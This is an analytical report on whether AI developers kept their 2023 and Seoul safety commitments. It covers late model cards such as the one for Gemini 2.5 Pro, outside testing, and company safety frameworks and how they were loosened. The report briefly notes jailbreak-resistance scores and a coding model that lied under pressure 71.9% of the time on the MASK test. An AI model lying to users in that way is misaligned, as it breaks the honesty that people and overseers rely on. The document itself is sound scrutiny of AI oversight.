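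A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concluded that the updated Deep Think had apparently run on this new model for seven days before Google announced it. The timing and the scores make that plausible but don't prove it, since a mode can also improve by using more computation on each answer. A critic can object without knowing which model it ran on, because performance had jumped so much that tests of the older model were a poor guide to what users could now do. Google DeepMind had also given an earlier version of the mode its own report, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

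Meta's Contemplating mode, which runs several AI agents on a problem in parallel and combines their answers, gives more direct evidence that a mode can change the risks. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found no new kinds of chemical or biological risk, but found that the extra reasoning improved performance on "dual-use" tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Meta could only learn this by testing the mode separately. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*, Meta introduced the mode in April 2026, rolled it out gradually and published the report on 3 June. Some users may therefore have had the mode for much less than the full 56 days before the report came out.

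### Updates under the same name

The decision to write a new safety report should depend on whether the previous one still describes the model accurately. The model's name is a poor guide, because a company can release an entirely different model under the same name or change the version number after a small adjustment to the model's tone.

Companies have reported on updated models in different ways. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI supplemented an earlier report with the *GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum*, which provides new baseline safety results for the updated versions. Meta wrote a separate report for an update to Muse Spark, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, the week of the launch. Either method can satisfy the 2023 commitment, but a supplement does so only if it and the original report together cover everything the commitment lists.

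Gradual change is harder to deal with. A company might release ten updates in a year, each too small to count as "significant", and end up with a far more capable model that has no report of its own. Critics can guard against this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full report, rather than with the previous update, though the text doesn't prescribe this method.

### Smaller and cheaper models

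In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. If the baseline moves as better models are released, OpenAI's reason holds under both 2023 clauses, since a model weaker than its developer's best is also weaker than the industry's best. The reason fails if the baseline is fixed at GPT-4, because OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4.

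Kahn and Nolan also made the practical objection that, without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1's risks had crossed the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. The company's tests of GPT-4o, a less capable model, had found some risks below that level.

The release was also hard to call minor, since GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on a standard software test and OpenAI made it available to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 May. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reports that OpenAI then published some safety scores on a new web page. The model did well at refusing plainly harmful requests (0.99 out of 1) but scored only 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini. Developers had already been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month by then, and they would have wanted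 the jailbreak score from the start.

A much smaller model may not need its own full report. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* concentrates on the two main models and puts results for the others in an appendix. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card refers to an evaluation of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro for its frontier safety assessment. Relying on a larger model's results is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, because a small model is unlikely to contain more information about pathogens than a larger one from the same series. It works less well for safeguards, which may be easier to bypass in a small model. Google tested Flash-Lite separately for child safety and other harmful content.

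Relying on an older model's documentation is riskier, because a newer model may fail in different places. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the model's known limitations. Specialised versions need even more care. In 2025, responding to Google's statement that it would publish its fuller safety reports "once per model family", Bankston warned that a model fine-tuned (trained further) for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from.

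### Models used only inside the company

The 2023 reporting commitment excludes models that only a company's own staff use, along with any model the company withdraws before public release. This leaves out some serious risks. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies often run models internally when "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Staff may also give an internal model access to valuable code and computing power that no customer could reach.

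The Seoul commitments are a better basis for questions about such models, though they don't require a company to publish a report on each one.

If the company later releases the model, the 2023 duty begins on the release date. Long internal use gives the company no extra time and weakens any excuse for a late report, because a company whose staff have used a model for three months has had that long to test it and write down the results.

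## Gemini 2.5 Pro: judging a release whose safety report came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model 22 days later. The dispute over that delay is better documented than most because Google publicly revised the report several times and gave reporters a series of statements, so readers can compare what the company said in April with what it said in August.

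The release was almost certainly within the scope of the commitments. Google had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul texts, and the public could use the model for free. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 14.0% for the best of the listed rivals. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, it scored 63.8%, below the 70.3% of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google could have used that one result to make a weak argument that Gemini wasn't "overall more powerful" than its rivals, but it doesn't seem to have tried.

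### From the release to the parliamentarians' letter

The dates below come from Google's documents, press reports (chiefly TIME) and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model as "experimental", without a safety report |
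| 2 April | 8 | Google states that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini explains that reports on experimental models come later |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card, with no dangerous-capability results and no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Google expands the card to 17 pages, adding those results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
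| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover a newer version of the model |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a technical report that describes the outside testing but names no testers |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI UK publishes a letter from 60 British parliamentarians |

TIME reports that by early April Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, posting on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google hadn't answered when they asked whether the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or its American counterpart had evaluated the model.

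Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested two explanations for the test results missing from the first model card, Kahn and Nolan reported. Either Google hadn't finished its safety testing, or it had adopted a policy of holding back results until it released a model to all its users.

The August letter, organised by PauseAI UK (2025), was addressed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). Joseph Miller, PauseAI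 UK's director, told TIME that other companies' conduct also worried the group, but that it had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. The group also demonstrated outside DeepMind's London office, in what PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes as its biggest protest yet.

In its background paper, PauseAI accuses Google of violating the *spirit* of Seoul commitment I, on assessing risks before deployment, but of *explicitly* violating commitment VIII, on explaining the role of outsiders. Google replied that it was fulfilling all its public commitments, including the Seoul ones.

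### Public reporting under the 2023 commitments

The first card contained only some of the four items that the 2023 text lists for a safety report. The table compares that card with the 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and with the June technical report, *Gemini 2.5*.

| Item in the 2023 text | 16 April card | 9 May card | June technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
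| Safety evaluations, including dangerous capabilities | Some content-safety scores; dangerous-capability tests listed without results | Dangerous-capability results in four areas | Updated results in the same four areas |
| Limits that affect suitable uses | Brief and general, such as a tendency to invent facts | Much the same | More specific, such as repeating old actions during very long tasks |
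| Societal risks such as bias | No discussion of bias | No discussion of bias | Tests of unfounded assumptions about people in images, with differences by skin tone |
| Results of adversarial testing | "Low violation rates" in internal tests, no red-teaming figures | No red-teaming figures for content safety | Figures from automated attacks, and outside testers' findings |

Some of the April scores were also less informative than they looked. Google reported that, on one automated test, the model broke its content rules 3.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. It gave neither model's actual rate, so a reader couldn't tell whether the new model broke the rules 1% of the time or 30%. In May Google rescored the same model with revised tests and reported an improvement of 7.0 points. The June report gave some absolute figures. Google's automated attackers produced violations of its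 dangerous content policy at a rate of 24.3%, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The case for a breach depends mostly on timing. The reporting commitment sets no deadline, but the introduction to the White House text comes close to setting one. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which it says means testing them and making the results public. On that basis, a report is due no later than the day of release. The weakness of this argument is that the introduction states principles, while the companies' specific undertakings come later in the text and leave the date open.

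A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would follow when the final version of the model came out.

Google is most fairly judged to have met this promise late. The 22-day wait for the model card did not break the letter of the commitment, but the card wasn't yet the report Google had promised, unless "should include" makes the whole list optional. The dangerous-capability results took 34 days, and the material on bias and red-teaming took about three months. The delay was less consistent with the spirit of the commitment, because it left a very large number of users without a safety report for three weeks.

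### Transparency under Seoul VII

In Seoul commitment VII, Google promised to be publicly transparent about how it carries out commitments I to VI. Commitment I, the most relevant here, commits companies to assessing a model's risks before deploying it. Google therefore owed the public some account of the assessment it had made before 25 March.

The expanded card provides most of what a reader would want to know about the results. Google DeepMind's safety framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks, and Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within months. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and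 speeding up its work on safeguards. The first card didn't mention this finding, which was probably the most important one about the model's safety.

It is much less clear when Google ran these tests, because its accounts don't quite match:

- On 2 April it told Nolan and Kahn that its testing before release had included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". The statement didn't specifically mention the framework's tests for dangerous capabilities.
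- The 16 April card lists the framework's tests among the evaluations "held prior to release".
- The 9 May card no longer contains the words "prior to release". It puts the framework's tests in a separate section without dates, and explains there that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made Google confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

An editor may have innocently dropped the missing words because by May the card covered two versions of the model and the phrase no longer suited both. But the passage about Gemini 2.0 suggests that Google may have released the new model based on the old one's results and finished testing the new one afterwards.

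Google's framework allows this kind of inference. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level. Commitment I requires a company to assess risks but doesn't require new tests of every model, so this kind of assessment might technically comply. It would be a weak basis for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, though, because results from an older model are least reliable when the new model is much more capable. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google ran its full set of tests because the model showed "marked improvements across the board".

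Google was late in meeting commitment VII for the test results. It is unclear whether it also kept commitment I, because the card does not give the date on which the dangerous-capability tests finished.

PauseAI was right to accuse Google of breaking the spirit of commitment I rather than its letter, but even for that its evidence is indirect. The group relies on the report being late and on the first card not mentioning outside testing. A late report doesn't show that the assessment was late, and the commitment only suggests that companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The changes between the April and May cards are better evidence for the group's suspicion, although they don't prove it.

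### The account of outside testing under Seoul VIII

Commitment VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society help assess their models' risks. Google gave its explanation in pieces over five months. In early April, the company did not answer reporters' questions about government testing, and the first model card mentioned only internal teams. The 28 April update referred to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

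The June technical report was an improvement. *Gemini 2.5* says that Google paid a small set of outside groups to test the model and gave them several weeks with it. The groups could query the model and turn its safety filters down or off, but they couldn't inspect its internal workings. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, and Google's experts then rated the severity of the findings. One group had specialists play attackers planning a chemical or biological mission and found that the model's steps were too broad to enable a malicious actor.

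That explains how outsiders took part, which is what the commitment's wording requires. But the report doesn't name the groups, and it's vague about governments. A copy from November 2025 says Google engages "a government body" to test models with new capabilities or large improvements, so PauseAI's complaint that the later reports don't state whether governments had been involved is a little too strong. Still, the report doesn't name the body or say whether it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

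Google did not give details until after the parliamentarians' letter, when a spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with UK AISI and other outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also said that UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The date changes how Google's public statement reads. The company said that its models undergo safety checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would probably take this to mean checks before release. The statement can still be accurate, because Google went on developing the model and issued new versions in May and June. For the March version, though, UK AISI's work can't have influenced the decision to release. (The Seoul text doesn't promise UK AISI access before release, so the timing alone doesn't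 breach it.)

The other outside testers may also have started late. According to the technical report, they concentrated on a version labelled 6 May, six weeks after the launch. Outsiders could have tested the March model earlier, but no document Google published describes such tests.

This charge has the most support in the text of any that PauseAI made. When the letter appeared, Google hadn't met commitment VIII with respect to governments, although reporters had asked it directly in April. Google could argue that the commitment asks only for a general explanation, mentions governments as an example, and sets no deadline. These arguments might excuse not naming a small contractor, but they don't work well for governments, the first outside group the commitment lists. Google's later answer to TIME provided most of the missing information, so from late August the better finding is "met late".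 But Google gave that answer to a magazine, so people who read only its safety reports wouldn't have found it.

### How Google's defences hold up

Google's first explanation was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company used such limited releases to gather feedback and improve a model before its production launch. Google would publish a report on the tests it had already done when that launch came. This is a poor reason to delay the report for a model that Google had just given to all its free users, though it would be a good one for a trial with a few thousand chosen testers. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the letter's signatories, compared Google to a carmaker asking the public for feedback when the brakes don't work.

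Google's model cards also undermine the defence. The April card describes a model called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the May card, Google explains that it now calls that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". So only the label changed between 25 March and 16 April, and whatever made the model ready for a safety report in April was already true in March.

A better defence is that no text sets a number of days. This is correct, and is why the findings above are "met late" rather than "not met". But a promise without a date doesn't normally let whoever made it act whenever convenient. If a landlord promises to tell tenants about known faults in the boiler, a letter that arrives three weeks after they move in is late, even if the lease gives no deadline. Google also controlled the dates of both the release and the report, so it could have released the model later if it needed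 more time to write the report.

Google said it had already tested the model. If that is true of every test, Google kept commitment I, but reporting is a separate promise. A company that has finished its tests has less excuse for not publishing the results, because it only has to write them up. Google's statement may also be incomplete, since the company disclosed little about when it ran its dangerous-capability tests.

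Both texts allow companies to withhold some information. Google doesn't appear to have relied on either exception in public, and they wouldn't have helped much. It published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, and it's hard to see what could have made them too sensitive to publish a month earlier. The exceptions justify some of what Google still left out, such as the exact questions it asked the model about pathogens, but not the testers' names, because commitment VIII has no exception in the UK government text.

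### Can a late report inform the decision to release?

The most serious charge against Google is that a safety report published after millions of people can use a model comes too late to influence its release. This is true, but a report published on the day of release also comes too late, because the company has already made its decision. Managers base that decision on internal results, which they can see whether or not anyone publishes them.

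A safety report published on release day proves that the tests were complete by then, because a company can't publish results it doesn't have. When the report comes weeks later, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of when it did the testing, and Google's account was incomplete.

The published documents don't show whether Google ran its hacking tests before or after releasing the model, which matters far more than the 22-day delay in publishing the card. Google may have run the tests in early March, seen that the model had passed an alert threshold but not a critical level, and released it with that knowledge. In that case, the delay deprived the public of information but didn't affect the decision. Or Google may have run the tests in April and learned of the alert only after hundreds of millions of people had access. The outcome would have been the same, since the model turned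 out to be below the critical level, but Google would have been relying on an extrapolation from Gemini 2.0 when it took the risk.

Other people's decisions also depended on the report. A company choosing a model for customer service in early April could have used the content-safety scores, and a hospital's security team might have wanted to know that a free model had become noticeably better at hacking.

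There is a reasonable argument for allowing some delay, since staff who have to publish on launch day may rush the tests or write a thin report. A fixed period of, say, two weeks would reduce that pressure while still letting outsiders see when a report was overdue. But a company would have to announce the period beforehand and state in the report when it finished each test. The letter's signatories asked for something close to this, and Google didn't take up the request in its reported replies.

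### What Google did for later Gemini models

Google was much quicker to document its next version. The updated card is dated 9 May, three days after the date in that version's label. This was easier because Google repeated only some of the tests. It reran its automated content tests, a child-safety assessment and part of the hacking tests, and inferred from the March results that the new version was unlikely to reach the other critical levels.

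Google also changed how it publishes its results on dangerous capabilities. In April, it had promised separate reports "at regular cadences". By 9 May, it had removed that sentence and put the results in the model card. This is probably better for readers, who can find the results beside the model they concern, but it leaves Google without a stated schedule for publishing them. Google kept its plan to write a detailed technical report once per model family.

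Outside testing still covered only some models and versions. The groups that examined the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not test the final one. When Google wrote the technical report, its external safety testing had not included the smaller, cheaper Flash models, because the programme focused on the most capable models with the largest jumps in ability.

Google's later record on timing is mixed. The disputed Deep Think update came without new results, but a week later, in February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro together with a model card.

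Faster releases make the timing of reports more important. By 3 September 2026, Google had released four Flash models in 106 days but had not yet released its flagship (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). At roughly one model a month, a report published 22 days after a release would come out only a week or two before the next model.

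## Checking the safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework has a deadline, unlike the two texts that left Google room to argue over when its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was due. Companies agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, so anyone can start by checking whether a framework exists and when it came out. Judging the contents takes longer and must be repeated every few months because companies keep rewriting their frameworks.

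### Who published a framework

The deadline seems to have prompted the companies that were willing to comply to publish their frameworks. METR counted three detailed frameworks in August 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) counted twelve the following March, a month after the summit, and its December survey lists the same twelve. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories: the three early publishers plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined just before the summit.

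That leaves eight signatories. A company's absence from the survey doesn't prove a breach, because METR was comparing frameworks, not auditing compliance with the Seoul commitments. Each of the eight needs a separate check, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web index of the published documents, is a good place to begin.

IBM published a summary of its existing AI governance practices, which doesn't keep the promise of a framework "focused on severe risks". Samsung came closer with a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or similar device. The title suggests a narrower scope than Samsung agreed to, but whether the framework keeps the promise depends on whether it covers severe risks and sets thresholds for them.

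Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had almost nine months and published no framework that METR could find. These are the clearest breaches of the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI had no framework either, but the UK government added them to the list only three days before the summit. Their late addition excuses a delay of some months, but hardly one of more than a year. Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time, and both were on METR's list by March.

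*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, lists the same six companies as having published no framework. The text was revised after February 2026, but a company may have published one since, so its website is worth checking before accusing it of breaking the Seoul promise. That promise requires a public framework. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supply a framework to a regulator, but one that only the regulator sees wouldn't meet the requirement.

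### What the framework has to contain

The table checks a strong framework and a weak one against Seoul commitments I to V, using one question for each commitment. The strong one is version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, assessed through the passages that METR and Stelling et al. quote or describe. The weak one is the draft that xAI (2025) published on the day the Paris summit opened.

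| Question | Anthropic, version 2.2 | xAI, February 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I. Which severe risks does the company assess, and for which models? | Weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, with cyber operations under study | Malicious use and loss of control, but only for "future models not currently in development" |
| II. Are the thresholds specific enough to test? | Mostly. One is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | No. The limit on a virology test is "X% (e.g. 15%)" |
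| III. Does each threshold have a matching safeguard? | Yes, a set of "Required Safeguards" for each threshold | No, only examples of safeguards that xAI "may potentially utilize" |
| IV. Is there a rule for halting? | Yes, a commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate measures | Only in part. xAI would shut down a running system in an emergency |
| V. Does the company check that its safeguards still work? | Yes, against evidence that it specifies in advance | It intends to review its benchmarks regularly |

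Anthropic's framework passes, with two weaknesses. Experts could disagree about when help becomes "significant", and the halting rule had an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

The xAI draft fails on thresholds because it gives them as "X%", a placeholder that no model can be tested against. Its example figures were strict, though. The example limit on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge was 65%, while the draft lists GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 82.2%. If xAI had adopted these figures, its new models would have needed safeguards that pushed their scores well below what GPT-4 could reach without safeguards. The draft also left room for xAI to ignore a limit if the expected benefits of a release outweighed the risks on a particular benchmark.

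METR's December survey allows a rougher version of the checklist to be applied to all twelve frameworks. All of them include safeguards for deployed models, nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six include all four elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Commitment IV covers both development and deployment, so on METR's reading Amazon and xAI fell short of it because they had no condition for halting development.

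Naver, Cohere and Nvidia are the three without capability thresholds. This alone doesn't put them in breach of commitment II, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk or by the setting in which people use the model. Nvidia, for instance, sorts its models by capability, intended use and level of autonomy. Cohere's compliance is harder to defend, because METR found no halting condition of either kind in its framework, which concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Cohere did explain why it left out risks from autonomous models, arguing that the research on them was methodologically immature.

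Counting a framework's elements can also make it look stronger than it is. Meta's framework has thresholds and both halting conditions, but its critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model arguably doesn't reach the threshold.

### The framework xAI promised twice

xAI met the Paris deadline only if a draft counts. In its February draft, xAI promised to release an updated version "within three months", which set a second deadline of 10 May 2025. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the Midas Project found xAI had missed that deadline. The next version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, came 102 days after that deadline and more than six months after the summit.

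xAI's draft shouldn't count as meeting the Seoul commitment. Companies agreed to "demonstrate" responsible development by publishing a framework, and a document with blank thresholds that covers no existing model can't demonstrate much. OpenAI also labelled its first framework a beta, but that version limited what the company would release.

Because of the delay, the draft was still xAI's only framework when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Whether the draft covered Grok 4 depended on whether xAI was already developing the model in February, which outsiders could not know.

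In August xAI finally set two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. Both limits are testable, as commitment II asks, but the second is a low standard of honesty because a model could lie 49% of the time and still meet it. xAI also removed the draft's example limits on hacking tests. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded those limits.

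A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%, as Gallagher reports. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. But the threshold is a condition for "system deployment" with no exception for coding models, and xAI presumably knew one was coming when it published the threshold. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a bigger worry for models that act on their own, as coding agents do. A breach of commitment VI, the promise to adhere to I to V, is unlikely to get much clearer than this, because anyone can compare the limit with the score.

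OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, shows that the comparison is much harder when a threshold isn't a number. OpenAI classified the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. By Gallagher's account, the company conceded that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, its safeguards then depend on a condition it can't reliably detect, whereas under the Seoul text, companies should set thresholds that somebody can assess.

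### When a company rewrites its own framework

A company that finds a promise inconvenient can break it, as xAI did, or change it before the next release. The second course is harder to criticise because the new framework becomes the standard for judging the company. The main revisions that loosened or dropped something in 2025 and 2026 were these:

| Revision | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
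| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's release of a similar model became a possible ground for releasing a "critical risk" model | Safety will depend increasingly on real-world safeguards |
| xAI, August 2025 | The promise of outside red-teaming disappeared, and "would" became "may" in several places | No clear one |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | Some thresholds became vaguer, and comparisons with competitors could justify a release | No clear one |
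| Anthropic, February 2026 | The commitment to pause disappeared | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead |
| xAI, June 2026 | Both numerical limits disappeared | None in the framework |

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, before revising its framework, had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Experts disagreed about the new version, and some praised the company for publishing it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as tightening the requirements for reducing risk. This is partly right, since the framework still requires robust safeguards before the release of a highly capable model. But Stelling and colleagues noticed that the 2023 version also included a dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk, which OpenAI dropped.

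The changes to Google DeepMind's framework are easy to miss unless the two versions are read side by side. Version 2.0 defined one threshold as speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". In version 2.0, the company firmly committed to updating safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), but version 3.0 allows for updates if the company considers them necessary. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues accept that any of these changes might be harmless editing, but they found no record of the reasons, so it is hard for outsiders to tell.

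### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's revision was the most important because its policy had been the model for many of the others. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and careless developers would set the pace.

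Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a second reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, since finding such an ability could force an expensive slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Threshold rules in general have this weakness, because a company that has to stop when its tests reach a certain result has a motive to design tests that don't reach it.

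Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, viewed the change negatively at first but became more favourable. They point out that the old policy's escape clause already made the pause conditional. Under that policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker future safeguards and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The company kept its existing safeguards. It also promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use.

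They still worry that a published report concluding that the risk is too high won't draw the same reaction as a company that stops work, though they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both concerns seem worth taking seriously, but the second is very hard to check because a company that copies Anthropic's retreat needn't say so. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments, but that officially breaking them showed "higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

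### Does the Seoul text forbid these changes?

The Seoul text lets companies change their approaches if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. The narrower and more sensible reading of that clause is that a company may move a threshold or replace a safeguard, but its framework must still do what commitments I to V require. Checking a revision therefore means checking both the public explanation and whether the revised framework still meets those commitments.

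Google DeepMind's framework seems to fail the first test but probably passes the second, since it still has thresholds, safeguards and halting conditions. OpenAI explained its revision in general terms and kept the required parts. Its clause about rivals is hard to reconcile with commitment IV, under which a company proceeds only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold. OpenAI could answer that the Seoul text allows thresholds to reflect any "relevant risk factors", and that a rival's equally dangerous model is one of them. OpenAI would breach the commitment only if it relied on the clause to release a model whose risk it considers too high.

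Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic published its reasons at length, except that Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks. But commitment IV calls for a clear promise to stop if safeguards prove inadequate, and Anthropic's framework no longer contains one. Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model with inadequate safeguards still stands, because a company can't cancel a pledge to governments by editing its policy. On the broader reading of the clause, Anthropic's explanation would be enough.

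The framework from xAI (2026), in force since 30 June, does worst on thresholds. xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits when the company rewrote the document in December to comply with California's new law, but the company removed them from the June version without explaining why in the text. The June version does have a firmer halting rule than its predecessors, because xAI now promises to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". But without a stated limit on risk, nobody outside the company can show that xAI has broken this rule, and Grok Code Fast 1 would no longer be an obvious violation.

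### Keeping track of the versions

A complaint has to cite the version of the framework that was in force when the company acted. This takes some care with Anthropic, whose framework went through five versions in less than five months in 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Anthropic lists each version with its date and, for most, a marked-up comparison with the previous one. Where a company doesn't publish comparisons, critics need to save their own copies.

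Some companies now have two frameworks, one voluntary and one written to satisfy the law. Anthropic published its legal framework in December 2025. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May and called its older framework "the foundation" of its approach. Anyone checking the Seoul promise should use the voluntary framework, which is usually more detailed, and check the legal document for contradictions. Otherwise, a company might keep an ambitious policy on its website while treating only the thinner one as an obligation.

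### Systematic ratings

The Midas Project rated companies against the Seoul text itself. In a report on its Seoul Commitment Tracker, published nine days after the summit opened, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to keep at least one part of the promise. These included Mistral, which had no framework, xAI, which had a draft, and Meta, which had published a full document. It is fair to judge a promise by whether every part was kept, but this test doesn't distinguish companies that left out a paragraph from those that had no framework at all.

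Graded scores can make that distinction. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grades from A to F on seven criteria but did not apply them. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency. Scores range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

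Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). One possible reason is that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises.

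SaferAI based these percentages on criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to match those industries' practices, so the percentages don't measure compliance with the commitments. Some individual criteria resemble the numbered commitments, and their scores are more useful here than the totals. The pairing below is approximate.

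| Seoul commitment | Similar criterion | Scores across the twelve frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | Looking for previously unknown kinds of risk | Nine at 0%, none above 10% |
| II. Set thresholds | Defining how much risk is acceptable | All below 25% |
| III. Describe safeguards | Safeguards against loss of control | Median of 6% |
| IV. Set out processes and a halting rule | Procedures for deciding whether to proceed | Ten at 50% or more |
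| V. Keep improving | Checking that safeguards still work | Highest 43%, six at 10% or less |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | A senior executive responsible for risk | Median of 0%, only Anthropic above 25% |

On these criteria, companies did best at describing how they decide on a release but were much weaker at stating the limits that should guide the decision. A framework with this weakness can satisfy the part of commitment IV about "explicit processes" while leaving managers free to accept almost any level of risk.

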